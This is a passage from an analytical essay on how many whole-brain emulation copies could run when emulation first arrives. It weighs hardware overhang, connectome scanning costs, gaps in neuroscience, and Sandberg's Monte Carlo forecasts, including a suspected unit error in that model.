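The bandwidth row may be the most relevant, since existing brain simulations spend much of their time waiting for data. On that trend, even a 20-year delay would allow only about a hundred copies. The figures in the supercomputer row are probably much too high, because the roadmap's fast trend has already proved too optimistic.

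The formula holds spending constant, so it doesn't apply to the world's total hardware. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold per year, as they have recently, a five-year delay would multiply the number of copies the world could run by about a hundred, compared with by six on the slow trend. Most of the difference comes from buyers spending more. Sales can't keep growing this fast for long, since 20 years of such growth would make annual sales 90 million times as large.

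### Hanson's account of a delayed transition

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) argued that delay would make emulations arrive more suddenly. He assumed that people would have computers as powerful as a brain well before they knew how to program human-level intelligence. His scenario was neuroscience-limited, since emulation would become possible when people found good enough models of small brain units, such as synapses and cells.

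He kept that order in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum. If trends continued, he wrote, computers and brain scans would be fast and cheap enough in a few decades, but models of every relevant type of neuron part might well take longer. He guessed that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy only millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Such a sharp drop in cost after the first emulation makes sense only if most of the billions go on research and scanning. If hardware were the bottleneck, most of the money would go on the machine, and the first copy would need another machine like it.

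In the 1994 article, Hanson argued against politicians who might want to delay emulation. Computers would keep improving during the delay, so emulations would be cheaper to copy and to run fast when they arrived. Other supporting technologies would also be more mature. He thought the transition would then be more sudden, with a greater risk of military and social instability.

He also expected delay to increase inequality. If hardware is cheap enough to run even the earliest emulations very fast, they can gain experience and a reputation before others catch up. The same could happen if scanning a new person costs far more than copying an existing emulation. In either case, billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned might take nearly all the jobs.

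Hanson explains in economic terms how the copies get made. An emulated contract lawyer, for example, might agree to be copied if the copy could borrow the price of its hardware and still earn enough, after repayments, for a life worth living. The population could then grow as fast as factories could make the hardware and lenders would finance it. But every job is somewhat different, and new workers have to learn most of it from their colleagues, so Hanson thought the economy would need time to absorb them even if the computers were ready.

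Hanson says less in his later work about which requirement comes last. In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, he listed the same three requirements but deliberately skipped the transition and described the world once things had settled down. In *What if Cheap Emulations?*, a 2023 talk about his book *The Age of Em*, he suggested that the transition might take less than a decade.

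### Warning, suddenness and the number of people copied

The order of arrival also affects how much warning people would get. Sandberg expects plenty of warning if sufficient computing power arrives last. Working emulations of smaller animals would already show that the method was sound and that emulating a human brain only required a bigger computer. Anyone could then estimate from hardware trends when that would be possible.

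If neuroscience comes last, he thinks the breakthrough could come suddenly, perhaps after so many years without visible progress that people had stopped paying attention. Animal emulations would probably give less warning in this case. A missing rule for how synapses learn, for instance, would hold up both mouse and human models. Once someone found it, human emulation might soon follow.

Partial success would also be hard to notice, because an emulation that is almost right may be useless. Hanson thought that most early attempts would fail on details such as the hormonal regulation of emotions, and that the resulting minds would go mad. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes an exchange in which Hanson agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, that groups all over the world might be improving the technology, but that its usefulness would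 jump at a sharp threshold and cause a centralised economic shock.

If scanning is the last obstacle, the date of the first human emulation would be fairly predictable, but the number of emulations would rise abruptly. Sandberg regards scanning as mostly an engineering problem, which a serious project might solve in about a decade, like the effort to sequence the human genome. Animal emulations would already exist, and people could follow the progress of scanning from small brains to large ones. But computers would have kept improving in the meantime, so the first human scan could very quickly become thousands of running copies.

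Those copies would come from few people, because each new person would require another difficult scan. If neuroscience comes last, scanning may have been routine for years, and laboratories might have stored scans of many brains by the time the first model works, so the copies could come from far more people.

Hanson's reasons for expecting most emulations to be copies of a few people apply even when scanning is easy. In his 2012 talk, he guessed that about 300 people might be the source of most emulations, with trillions of copies between them, because employers would choose the most productive people to scan and copy. If hardware could run only a few copies at first, this concentration would at least happen more slowly. No single person's copies could fill a profession, and people scanned later would have time to catch up.

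Progress would not necessarily speed up in proportion to the number of copies. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of dividing up their work and combining the results. Shulman and Sandberg's argument has the same implication. If ten thousand scientists can't do ten years' work in one year, a million emulated scientists might not be able to either.

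Faster thinking would help more with work that has to be done in sequence. Salamon (2011) argued that if software is the bottleneck for AI, there may be enough hardware for the first AIs to think far faster than humans. Emulations have less room to speed up, since even the 2026 memo's optimistic maximum was about five times real time.

### Spending more to arrive earlier

A project waiting for cheaper computers can spend more instead. On the slow trend, a tenfold larger budget brings the first emulation forward by 6.4 years. Each copy is still extremely expensive at that point, which makes the start even more gradual.

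In Sandberg's model, each simulated project has a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars. When hardware is the limiting factor, a project succeeds as soon as its budget can buy enough computing to run one emulation in real time. A million dollars would then buy between a thousandth of an emulation and a whole one. If the first emulation needs a billion dollars of hardware, emulations might take another decade or two to become cheap enough to compete with human workers.

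A billion dollars no longer looks like a sensible upper limit on the hardware budget. The largest AI data centre probably has around 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would cost tens of billions of dollars at tens of thousands each. Larger budgets make it less likely that computing power will be the last requirement to be met. If it still is, the first copy could be even less affordable than in Sandberg's model.

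If neuroscience is the limiting factor, buying more computers increases the number of copies that can run when emulation first succeeds, but it doesn't make emulation arrive sooner unless the extra computing helps solve the scientific problem.

### Finer models as a substitute for knowledge

Abundant hardware might make up for missing knowledge, since a project could simulate a synapse's chemistry instead of looking for a short rule that describes its behavior. The project would succeed earlier, but a single emulation would use some or all of the hardware that looked spare.

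Needing a more detailed model could use up most or all of the spare hardware. By the corrected roadmap figures, a model at the electrophysiology level (level 5) needs about 100 times as much arithmetic as a spiking network (level 4). Suppose a 20-year delay has left room for 1,300 spiking-network copies on the slow trend, but the spiking network leaves out something important and doesn't work. The same hardware could run 13 copies at the electrophysiology level. If that level also failed, the hardware couldn't run even one copy in real time at the metabolome level (level 6), which needs at least another 100 times as much arithmetic. On the fast trend, the 250,000 copies would shrink to 2,500 at level 5 and at most 25 at level 6.

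This objection is serious because it suggests that a project could avoid much of the delay on which the overhang depends. But a project that replaced missing neuroscience with a chemical simulation would need a scanner that could record chemicals throughout the brain, which electron microscopes mostly can't do. Without one, more computing would not help. The modellers would also have to know how fast the relevant reactions go, which would itself require a large body of neuroscience.

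The finer model might not use up the spare hardware for long, either. Once it worked, experimenters could remove one process after another to see which ones made no difference, which is much easier in a computer than in living tissue. Two participants in the 2007 workshop expected something like this. If arithmetic is the limit, going from level 5 to level 4 would let the same machines run 1,300 copies instead of 13. In that case, the project would run its first emulation early and most of its copies later, once somebody found the simpler model.

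### Computing as a tool for neuroscience

Computing and knowledge affect each other in practice, though Shulman and Sandberg's argument is clearest if they advance separately. *Why early singularities are softer* mentions several ways in which better hardware had improved AI, including larger datasets and programs that evolve new algorithms. Brain modellers could likewise use cheap computing to test millions of candidate rules against recordings. The longer neuroscience delayed emulation, the more computing they would have to solve the problem, which would tend to shorten the delay and limit the overhang. Sandberg's model treats scanning and neuroscience as separate, and he suggested that it should let them speed each other up.

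Creating emulations by fitting a model to data could also leave spare hardware, even if computing power is the last requirement to be met. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) argues that if AI similar to a language model reaches human level, the hardware that trained it will be able to run about a million copies. Training takes so much more computing than running one copy that even a project at the limit of its budget would end up with a large surplus.

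Whether this applies to emulation depends on how much computing it takes to fit a brain model, which nobody has estimated well. Suppose a project needs 1,000 trial runs of the whole brain, each covering a simulated year, and wants to finish within a year. It needs enough hardware to run 1,000 simulations at once in real time. Once it succeeds, the trials stop and all of that hardware is free to run copies of the working emulation. If the modellers could instead fit each type of neuron and synapse separately, they would need far less computing, and the surplus might be small.

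The computing requirement also depends on the quality of the program. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern chess program Stockfish plays at the same level on an ordinary 1994 PC. So with better software, an ordinary PC would have been enough three years before the match.

An emulation project could be in the same position. If a team got its first emulation to work on a million H100s, and its programmers then cut that to the memo's target of 20,000, the same chips could run 50 copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better software can bring rapid AI progress on existing hardware, because software improvements don't have to wait for factories. Emulation has less room for such gains because the program still has to store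 a particular person's synapses.

### Slower progress and competing uses

The overhang also depends on hardware continuing to improve during the delay. If progress stopped five years after a budget could first afford one copy, waiting another 15 years for neuroscience would add no more copies. On the slow trend, the budget would then pay for six copies instead of 1,300.

Energy limits could slow hardware progress. Erasing a bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat, known as the Landauer limit. Sandberg found that past trends in energy efficiency would increasingly run into this limit after 2050. Efficiency could then keep improving at the old rate only if computers avoided erasing information, which is possible in principle. Until then, better efficiency adds to the overhang, because a later emulation needs less electricity per copy. An early emulation limited by hardware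 could need so much power that its owners would struggle to run a second copy even if they had the chips.

Finally, hardware that could run emulations may already be in use for other work. AI Impacts' account of overhang applies only if people switch the hardware to the new use. Hanson's 1994 scenario largely avoided this problem by assuming that human-level AI would remain out of reach, so human minds would still be scarce and valuable when emulation arrived.

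In a footnote to the same article, however, Hanson suggested that delay would make a transition to molecular manufacturing less sudden, because ordinary manufacturing would have more time to catch up. The same reasoning applies to emulation if AI keeps improving while neuroscience is stuck. Data centres would be much larger by the time the first emulation worked, but AI agents would already be using them, and an emulation would get chips only where it could earn more than the agents did.

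## Which requirement now looks likely to be met last

Spare hardware builds up only if the computers are ready before the scanning or the neuroscience. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote instead that if people pursued emulation successfully, the likeliest obstacles were raw computing power and the money to build large automated scanning facilities. They thought that working out how neurons and synapses behave from their appearance would take a "research push", but that models of neurons would otherwise improve at an ordinary pace.

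In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues instead considered the shortage of biological data a more fundamental problem than the limits of today's hardware. Schons, who led that project, also thinks the central challenge is getting the data to set a model's parameters correctly, rather than storing the parameters or computing with them.

The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because Sandberg and Bostrom were asking what would hold emulation back once the science was going well, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues describe what is holding it back now. The difference is clearest for small brains. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and Schons estimates that a single computer chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple neurons. Yet the most advanced worm model that the 2026 memo mentions, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movements but cannot learn.

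Today's computers could also handle a more detailed worm emulation. By the roadmap's estimate, emulation at the metabolome level (level 6) takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per neuron, so a worm would need 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or about 450 H100s. Worm emulation must therefore be missing something other than computing power.

### Which brains have maps

The first complete wiring map of a nervous system, or connectome, was of the worm *C. elegans* and appeared in 1986. Schons counts connectomes of nine more worms and two fruit flies since then. The FlyWire project's main paper, published in October 2024, maps 139,255 neurons in a female fly's brain.

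In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) and called it the largest brain map to date. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, a paper on the same map, reports 166,691 neurons. Seven electron microscopes took 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue, and correcting the software's tracing errors took 44 person-years. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes how another team imaged a female fly's brain and nerve cord together. That team cut the tissue into 7,010 slices and expected to find about 160,000 neurons.

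Forty-four person-years is about half an hour per neuron, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that the first version of the FlyWire map took 33 person-years, which is also about half an hour per neuron, so the labour per neuron didn't fall between the two maps. Sandberg and Bostrom already suspected in 2008 that interpreting the images was more of a bottleneck than collecting them.

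In the male map, the software also missed about 19 per cent of the real synapses, and about 18 per cent of the synapses it reported were false. These errors matter less where two neurons share dozens of synapses, but an emulation that included every reported synapse would contain millions of false ones.

The first wiring maps of vertebrate brains are also appearing. *Fish Fire&Wire* describes a wiring diagram of a young zebrafish's whole brain, which the Janelia Research Campus made with Harvard and Google. The team had recorded the same fish's neurons while it behaved, so they can compare its wiring with its neural activity. A Harvard conference poster, *Recurrent Networks Across Inter- and Intra- Regions*, describes a similar dataset that also includes the signals to the fish's muscles. Zanichelli and colleagues had called such matched datasets exceptionally rare. Schons puts the cost of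 the Harvard, Janelia and Google collaboration at over $10 million since 2019. Harvard has released another whole-brain fish scan, with 187,053 cell bodies, for outside collaborators to help correct.

Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. They have imaged about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex and a similar amount of human cortex, but a whole mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres and a human brain about 1.2 million. A US National Institutes of Health project aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

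### What a human scan would cost

Twenty of the best electron microscopes would need about four years to image a mouse brain. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so by the memo's estimate, imaging one would take 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion.

The main alternative is expansion microscopy. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to about twenty times its original width, which makes synapses large enough to see with an ordinary light microscope. The best current method took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that rate a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years, longer than with electron microscopy. Light microscopes that collect images 56 times faster already exist, but their resolution is too low for this job. Combining their speed with the better tissue preparation would cut the total to 16,000 microscope-years, and the microscopes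 would cost about $4 billion, but this low estimate assumes an instrument that nobody has yet built.

Correcting the tracing could cost far more than the imaging. Expert reviewers of the human cortex fragment spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that pace, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours.

Schons expects software to remove most of this work. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Schons now thinks it could take about five years and $100 million. One reason is PATHFINDER, a Google program that checks whether a traced cell has a plausible shape, which reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. Another is a method from the non-profit E11 Bio that gives each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins so that software can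 tell neighbouring cells apart.

An 80-fold reduction is enough to make a mouse map affordable, but not a human one, which would still take nearly four billion hours of work, or about two million working years. Schons calculates that the full cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent for a human map to cost a billion dollars. That cost was $16,500 for the first worm map and is about $100 in recent projects on small animals. Proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents, whose neurons are larger and have more branches.

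If proofreading becomes almost fully automatic, scanning is mostly a matter of buying enough equipment. Estimates of its cost run from $4 billion to $100 billion, in the same range as the largest AI data centres. Sandberg and Bostrom thought extra money could fairly easily buy larger scanning facilities or computers, but would do less to fill gaps in neuroscience.

### Recording living neurons

A wiring map leaves out much of what a model needs. Mineault explains that the map gives the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes, or how readily each neuron fires. The usual way to find these values is to record living neurons and adjust the model until its activity matches the recordings.

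According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual spikes. Calcium imaging, which detects the rise in calcium when a neuron is active, records nearly the whole brain of a young zebrafish and about a million neurons in mouse cortex. Methods fast enough to show individual spikes reach only tens of thousands of neurons. In *C. elegans*, the best recordings cover about half the neurons of a worm held still and less than a third when it crawls, because software can't keep track of cells in a twisting body.

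Schons estimates that recording every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times per second would require 14 billion measurements per second. Current optical methods can record a million cells 20 times per second, or 20 million measurements per second, which is 700 times too few. A human brain would require 860,000 times the current rate. Better cameras alone would not close the gap, because light penetrates only a little way into brain tissue. Using electrodes instead would damage the tissue. Schons expects whole-brain recording to remain infeasible in mammals even after proofreading is solved.

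Modellers will therefore have to infer how neurons behave from scans of dead tissue. The Berkeley fly model offers some hope because it reproduced feeding with very crude settings. It gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set each connection's strength to its number of synapses times a single constant, which the researchers found by trial and error. Nexithon Technologies concludes from the later fly model in a simulated body that wiring determines more of behaviour than most neuroscientists expected.

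Flies may be an unusually easy case. Mineault notes that their brains vary little between individuals and that wiring largely determines what their circuits do, whereas much more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex. The videos people posted after the release of the male map, showing the virtual fly playing games such as *Beat Saber* and *Doom*, are even weaker evidence. Mineault examined the projects whose code was available and found that most did not run the full path from sensation to movement. The creator of the *Beat Saber* fly had trained it so heavily on one song that it made little use of what it saw. Other people had added a flexible learning program that produced most of the behavior.

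Matching a recording of neural activity doesn't prove that a model's settings are right, because many different settings can produce the same activity. Zanichelli and colleagues want more experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and measure how the rest respond.

### The rules for lasting change

An emulation also needs rules for how its synapses change with experience, which the memo treats as the critical uncertainty. The physics of how a neuron responds within milliseconds is well established, but much less is known about how synapses strengthen over hours, or form and disappear over weeks.

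These slow changes are hard to measure because the microscopes with enough resolution destroy the tissue, so an experimenter can't image the same synapse twice. Laboratories can study repeated changes in neurons grown in a dish, but those neurons may not behave as they would in a brain.

The memo argues that small errors in these rules would matter. Sedatives called benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and changing one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. By contrast, people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore seem normal at first but then drift from the original person in mood, learning and personality, and its makers could take months to notice.

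The cost of finding the rules is even less certain than that of scanning. By the memo's estimate, a million measurements on laboratory-grown neurons would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many are needed. Simulating the chemistry instead would currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement. The expense would probably not recur for each person, since people differ more in their wiring than in these rules.

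Without a great deal of help from AI, neuroscience looks like the requirement most likely to be met last. Engineers can estimate the price of a human scan, and the computer industry improves its chips whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain. But few people are working on the missing neuroscience. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom warned in 2008 that automated methods for reading the properties of cells from images were among the hardest technologies to forecast, because few researchers worked on them and they had little commercial support.

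### Schons's dates and budgets

Schons gives dates for three stages, each of which depends on success at the one before:

| Brain | Optimistic date | Optimistic cost | Possible delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or young fish | 3 to 8 years from now | About $100 million | None given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | 10 more years |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20 to 50 more years |

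He adds that the mouse and human costs could easily be ten times higher. With the longer delays, the first human model would arrive between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

The human budget looks low even as an optimistic figure. Elsewhere in the essay, Schons extrapolates from the mouse and gets about a hundred billion dollars for the first human wiring map alone, and tens of billions for each later one. His budget therefore assumes that scanning will cost several times less than he extrapolates.

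These dates are also for a generic human brain, which modellers would assemble from many people's data. Schons does not expect the first models to preserve anyone's memories or personality. An emulation of a particular person, as Sandberg and Bostrom defined it, would come later. The distinction matters less for counting copies, because a generic brain that could learn and work would be worth copying too.

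### How AI could change the order

AI could shorten the delay in neuroscience by much more than the delay in scanning. Software can already trace cells, and better AI might design experiments, fit models and search for learning rules. But AI can't make chemicals soak into tissue faster or neurons mature overnight.

Schons doubts that AI would speed up the whole process much. Emulation requires dozens of steps, many of which must be done in order, and greatly speeding up one step does little if the next takes as long as before. Much of the work also depends on skills that take years to learn in a laboratory.

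The memo's author expects human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, which would be well before Schons's date for a human emulation. The memo then asks how quickly extremely capable AI could finish the job, and divides the remaining work into three stages:

- Learning the rules by which neurons work and change would take 3 to 12 months. Each batch of laboratory-grown neurons needs one to three months to mature before experiments can start.
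- Testing the method on mice would take 2 to 4 months, since at least one mouse brain must go through the whole process.
- Preparing, scanning and reconstructing a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months.

These add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo's very optimistic estimate is about six months, with around $10 billion of equipment, and its realistic estimate is more than a year. Even that assumes the factories can keep up with demand. A one-year scan would need 16,000 fast microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers, and a three-month scan would need about four times as many of both.

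Scanning destroys the brain, so if the modellers found afterwards that they had failed to record an important protein, they could not scan the same brain again. They would probably want to test the method on several mice first, and perhaps on monkeys, so a year looks more like a minimum than a forecast.

A shorter delay would give hardware less time to improve. On the roadmap's slow trend, a one-year wait would increase the number of copies a fixed budget could run by less than 50%. But AI would not remove the overhang that had already built up.

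AI could also change which requirement is met last. If AI solved the neuroscience within months, the project would still have to wait for microscopes and tissue preparation, so scanning would come last. If building the microscopes took several years instead of several months, the hardware overhang would keep growing because scanning, rather than neuroscience, was delaying emulation.

### The case that computing will still come last

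The answer changes if an emulation needs much more detail than a spiking network. The largest AI data centre, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, is probably big enough for a human-sized network of simple neurons, but it is far too small for the roadmap's electrophysiology and metabolome levels (levels 5 and 6).

The table estimates when a project with the budget for today's largest data centre could afford a big enough machine for each level. The first set of dates assumes that processing speed improves tenfold every 6.4 years, the roadmap's slow trend. The second assumes that memory bandwidth is the limit, that the shortfall is equally large, and that bandwidth improves tenfold every 9.8 years.

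| Level of detail | H100s needed | Shortfall today | Ready, if speed is the limit | Ready, if bandwidth is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, corrected | 15 million | 10 times | 2033 | 2037 |
| 6, at the level 5 rate per variable | 1.5 billion | 1,000 times | 2046 | 2056 |
| 6, as published | 150 billion | 100,000 times | 2059 | 2076 |

At level 5, computing would be ready well before Schons's optimistic date for a human model. At level 6, computing could easily be the last requirement met. If the biology is finished by the late 2040s, a project might wait another ten or twenty years for a computer, and there would be little spare hardware when the first emulation started. If the biology takes until the 2080s, computing would be ready first even on the latest date in the table.

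Higher spending would bring the dates forward. At the pace the largest data centre has been growing, a tenfold increase takes about two years. But electricity supply would be an obstacle to a thousandfold increase. With today's chips, 1.5 billion H100-equivalents would draw about 1,600 gigawatts, so a level 6 emulation would not be feasible until chips are much more efficient.

Needing finer detail would also delay scanning and neuroscience, which weakens the argument that computing would come last. Expansion microscopy can record proteins, but it shows only four to six kinds of protein at a time, or about 20 if technicians stain and photograph the same tissue repeatedly. At five per round, 20 proteins would take four rounds, raising the estimate for a human brain from 16,000 microscope-years to 64,000. Schons warns that hundreds of molecular labels might be necessary, and no current method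 can record that many across a whole brain.

Emulations of small animals could settle much of this before anyone builds a computer for a human emulation. If computing needs scale with the number of synapses, a fly model would need about four H100s at level 5 and between 440 and 44,000 at level 6. If a level 4 or 5 fly learned and behaved like a real one, computing would be much less likely to be the last requirement met. A mouse would be a better test, because learning shapes more of its brain, but it would need about 15,000 H100s at level 5 and at least 1.5 million at level 6, enough to fill the largest data centre in the world.

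## Forecasts of the number of copies at the date of arrival

The order in which computing, scanning and neuroscience arrive affects how many copies can run, but a forecast also needs dates. Sandberg's 2014 Monte Carlo model estimates them by simulating the future many times with different random inputs and counting how often each outcome occurs. Each simulation gives the year of the first emulation and the overshoot, which is the number of real-time copies that a million dollars of computing could run in that year.

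### One run of the model

Every run begins with random draws for five things:

- The level of detail, which is most often close to electrophysiology, sets how much computing power one copy needs.
- The computing budget lies between $1 million and $1 billion. A budget of $1 million to $10 million is as likely as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
- Computing power per dollar follows an S-shaped curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. To get a different curve each time, the program picks records at random from a historical dataset and fits the curve to those.
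- Serious work on scanning whole brains starts within 30 years of 2014 and takes roughly ten years, with a spread of ten.
- Neuroscience starts in the same year as scanning, but the time it takes has a much wider spread of 30 years.

The last requirement to be met sets the date of arrival, and the overshoot follows from that date:

overshoot = computing power per dollar at arrival × 1,000,000 ÷ computing power per copy

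Suppose a copy needs 10²² FLOP/s and the project has $100 million. The project can afford the computer once a dollar buys 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which happens in 2050 on this run's curve. If scanning and neuroscience are ready by then, the first emulation arrives in 2050, when $1 million buys enough hardware for a hundredth of a copy. If neuroscience isn't ready until 2070 and computing is another 10,000 times cheaper by then, $1 million buys enough hardware for 100 copies.

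The model leaves out the cost of scanning, which Sandberg listed as something to improve. Current estimates for scanning one human brain start at $4 billion, so including the cost would probably make scanning arrive last more often.

### What the 100,000 runs gave

Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. In a fifth of the runs, computing power levelled off before it was sufficient, and emulation never arrived. In the others, the median arrival date was 2064, half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and 2.4 per cent came before 2040. Computing was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of the successful runs, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

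Budget limits keep the overshoot of a hardware-limited run between 0.001 and 1, but the other runs have no such limit. The densest half of all runs have overshoots below 1,000, while a quarter reach several billion and a tenth reach 10¹⁶.

An average of these numbers would be meaningless. If a tenth of the runs have an overshoot of 10¹⁶, the mean is at least 10¹⁵, but in more than half of the successful runs a million dollars buys fewer than two copies, and usually less than one.

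The extreme cases occur when the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after decades of progress in computing. Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take them, and physical limits on energy efficiency are a good reason for doubt. Even if each copy needed only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, enough to model the average activity of groups of neurons, 10¹⁶ copies would need 10³¹ FLOP/s. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that conventional chips could at best perform about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, and those are very simple 4-bit operations. At that efficiency, the million-dollar computer would draw 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, roughly 600 times the world's electricity output. The model doesn't rule this out because it leaves out the cost of energy.

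### How the hardware data change the result

The main version uses a 2006 dataset by Koh and Magee for its history of computing. Earlier versions of the paper used data from the economist William Nordhaus, and an appendix reports the results from that data. Another appendix replaces the S-curve with a plain exponential, which never levels off.

| | S-curve, Koh and Magee's data | S-curve, Nordhaus's data | Plain exponential |
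|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which computing never becomes good enough | 20% | 51% | None |
| Median arrival | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053 to 2080 | 2047 to 2074 | 2101 to 2129 |
| Computing last | 56% | 32% | Usually |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | Seldom |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | Seldom |
| Overshoot | Often below 1,000, but a tenth reach 10¹⁶ | Similar, with less extreme high values | Mild |

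Computing is the obstacle in about two-thirds of all runs, both in the main version and with Nordhaus's data. In the remaining third, spare computers are available when emulation arrives. Out of every 100 runs in the main version, computing is never ready in 20 and is the last requirement met in another 45. With Nordhaus's data, the numbers are 51 and 16. Neuroscience replaces computing as the most common last requirement with Nordhaus's data because the percentages cover only the runs that succeeded, and these data turn many slow runs into failures.

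The two datasets differ much more on how many copies those spare computers could run. By 2100, the median curve from Koh and Magee's data gives about a trillion times as much computing per dollar as the median curve from Nordhaus's. Even within the newer data, the 90 per cent range for 2100 spans 37 orders of magnitude. At the top of that range, a dollar buys 3 × 10⁵² instructions per second, whereas Sandberg's own footnote on physical limits gives 10⁴⁰ operations per second for a one-kilogram computer that stores each bit in a single atom. The largest overshoots are artefacts of fitting an S-curve to data that don't yet show where the curve levels off.

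The plain exponential has no ceiling, but emulation arrives half a century later because the curve follows the average pace of progress over the whole historical record. That average was slower than the pace after 2000. With a faster exponential, computing would be ready early and the date would depend on scanning and neuroscience. Fitting separate exponentials to different periods could produce a faster curve, but Sandberg pointed out that a modeller who can choose where the periods begin and end can produce nearly any rate of progress.

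### Hanson's objection to the price floor

Hanson liked the model but objected to its S-curve. He was commenting on an earlier version, since the dates he quotes, including a median of 2059, come from Nordhaus's data. In that version, the cost of computing gets close to a permanent floor by about 2040 and project budgets never grow, so emulation stays unaffordable forever in many runs. Hanson complained that the paper didn't report how many. The later version reports that this happens in 51 per cent of runs with Nordhaus's data.

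Hanson accepted that physics sets limits and that progress might slow. But he found it very hard to believe that computing prices would soon stop falling for good while artificial minds still cost far more than biological ones, which seem far from optimal. He also thought that fixed budgets implied an end to economic growth.

Sandberg partly replies to this in the exponential appendix, where he grants that a physical limit need not set a minimum price, because a rich enough civilisation could afford vast resources. He still kept the limit on budgets. Ordinary economic growth would not have changed the results much, since a budget growing at 3 per cent a year takes 78 years to grow tenfold.

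Hanson's objection is also weaker than it sounds if an emulation needs a lot of detail. The failed runs imply only that a brain will always be cheaper than a computer that calculates everything the brain's cells do, which is a much more wasteful way to think. A computer that thinks in some other way could still be cheaper than a brain.

Electricity costs roughly indicate where the price floor might be for emulations on conventional chips. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* puts the remaining improvement in efficiency at about 200-fold. An emulation that needs 20,000 H100-equivalents draws 22 megawatts today, so at the limit it would draw 110 kilowatts, which costs $5.50 an hour at five cents per kilowatt-hour. An emulation that needs a million H100-equivalents would cost $275 an hour, and one at the corrected electrophysiology level, with 15 million, would cost over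 $4,000. At $5.50 an hour, an emulation would easily undercut a skilled worker, but at over $4,000 it never would unless someone found a simpler model or a different kind of computer. A permanent price floor is therefore less absurd than Hanson thought.

### A possible error in the units

The paper concludes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10²⁷ MIPS (millions of instructions per second), which it describes as roughly the proteome level. The figure was presumably meant to be in FLOP/s. If one instruction counts as one floating-point operation, 10²⁷ MIPS is 10³³ FLOP/s, ten million times the 2008 estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP/s for that level.

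The error may affect the results as well as the label. On the median curve of the main version, a million dollars buys 7.7 × 10²⁶ MIPS by 2100. A proteome-level copy needs only 10²⁰ MIPS, so even the smallest project could run millions of them. The results should therefore not have placed that level close to the limit of what is feasible, but they would have if the program compared requirements in FLOP/s with computing power in MIPS without converting between them.

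The date of 2115 in the exponential version also suggests that the program did not convert FLOP/s to MIPS (millions of instructions per second). A copy at the electrophysiology level (10²² FLOP/s as published) on a budget of $32 million, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, requires about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per dollar. In 2007 a dollar bought about one MIPS, so reaching that level in 2115 would mean a tenfold improvement only every 13 years, about half the speed of even the slow trend for ordinary computers. If the program used the FLOP/s figure as MIPS, the implied pace is a tenfold improvement about every seven years, much closer to the historical record.

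If this is what happened, the main version overstates the computing required by a factor of a million. After correction, a typical exponential run would have enough computing around 2070, and many runs that the paper counts as hardware-limited would be limited by neuroscience instead. Nordhaus's version doesn't seem to have the problem. Its median curve levels off where a typical budget buys about 2 × 10²² operations per second, close to what emulation at the electrophysiology level requires. About half of its runs fail, as one would expect from a median so close to the requirement. Only Sandberg's original code could show whether the error occurred, but the split of 32, 17 and 51 per cent looks safer to quote.

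Sandberg described the model behind these percentages as mostly a combination of "the author's own guesses" and warned that the split between the three requirements depends heavily on them.

### What has changed since 2014

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, ten times the largest budget in the model. In all of 2023, Anthropic spent $433 million.

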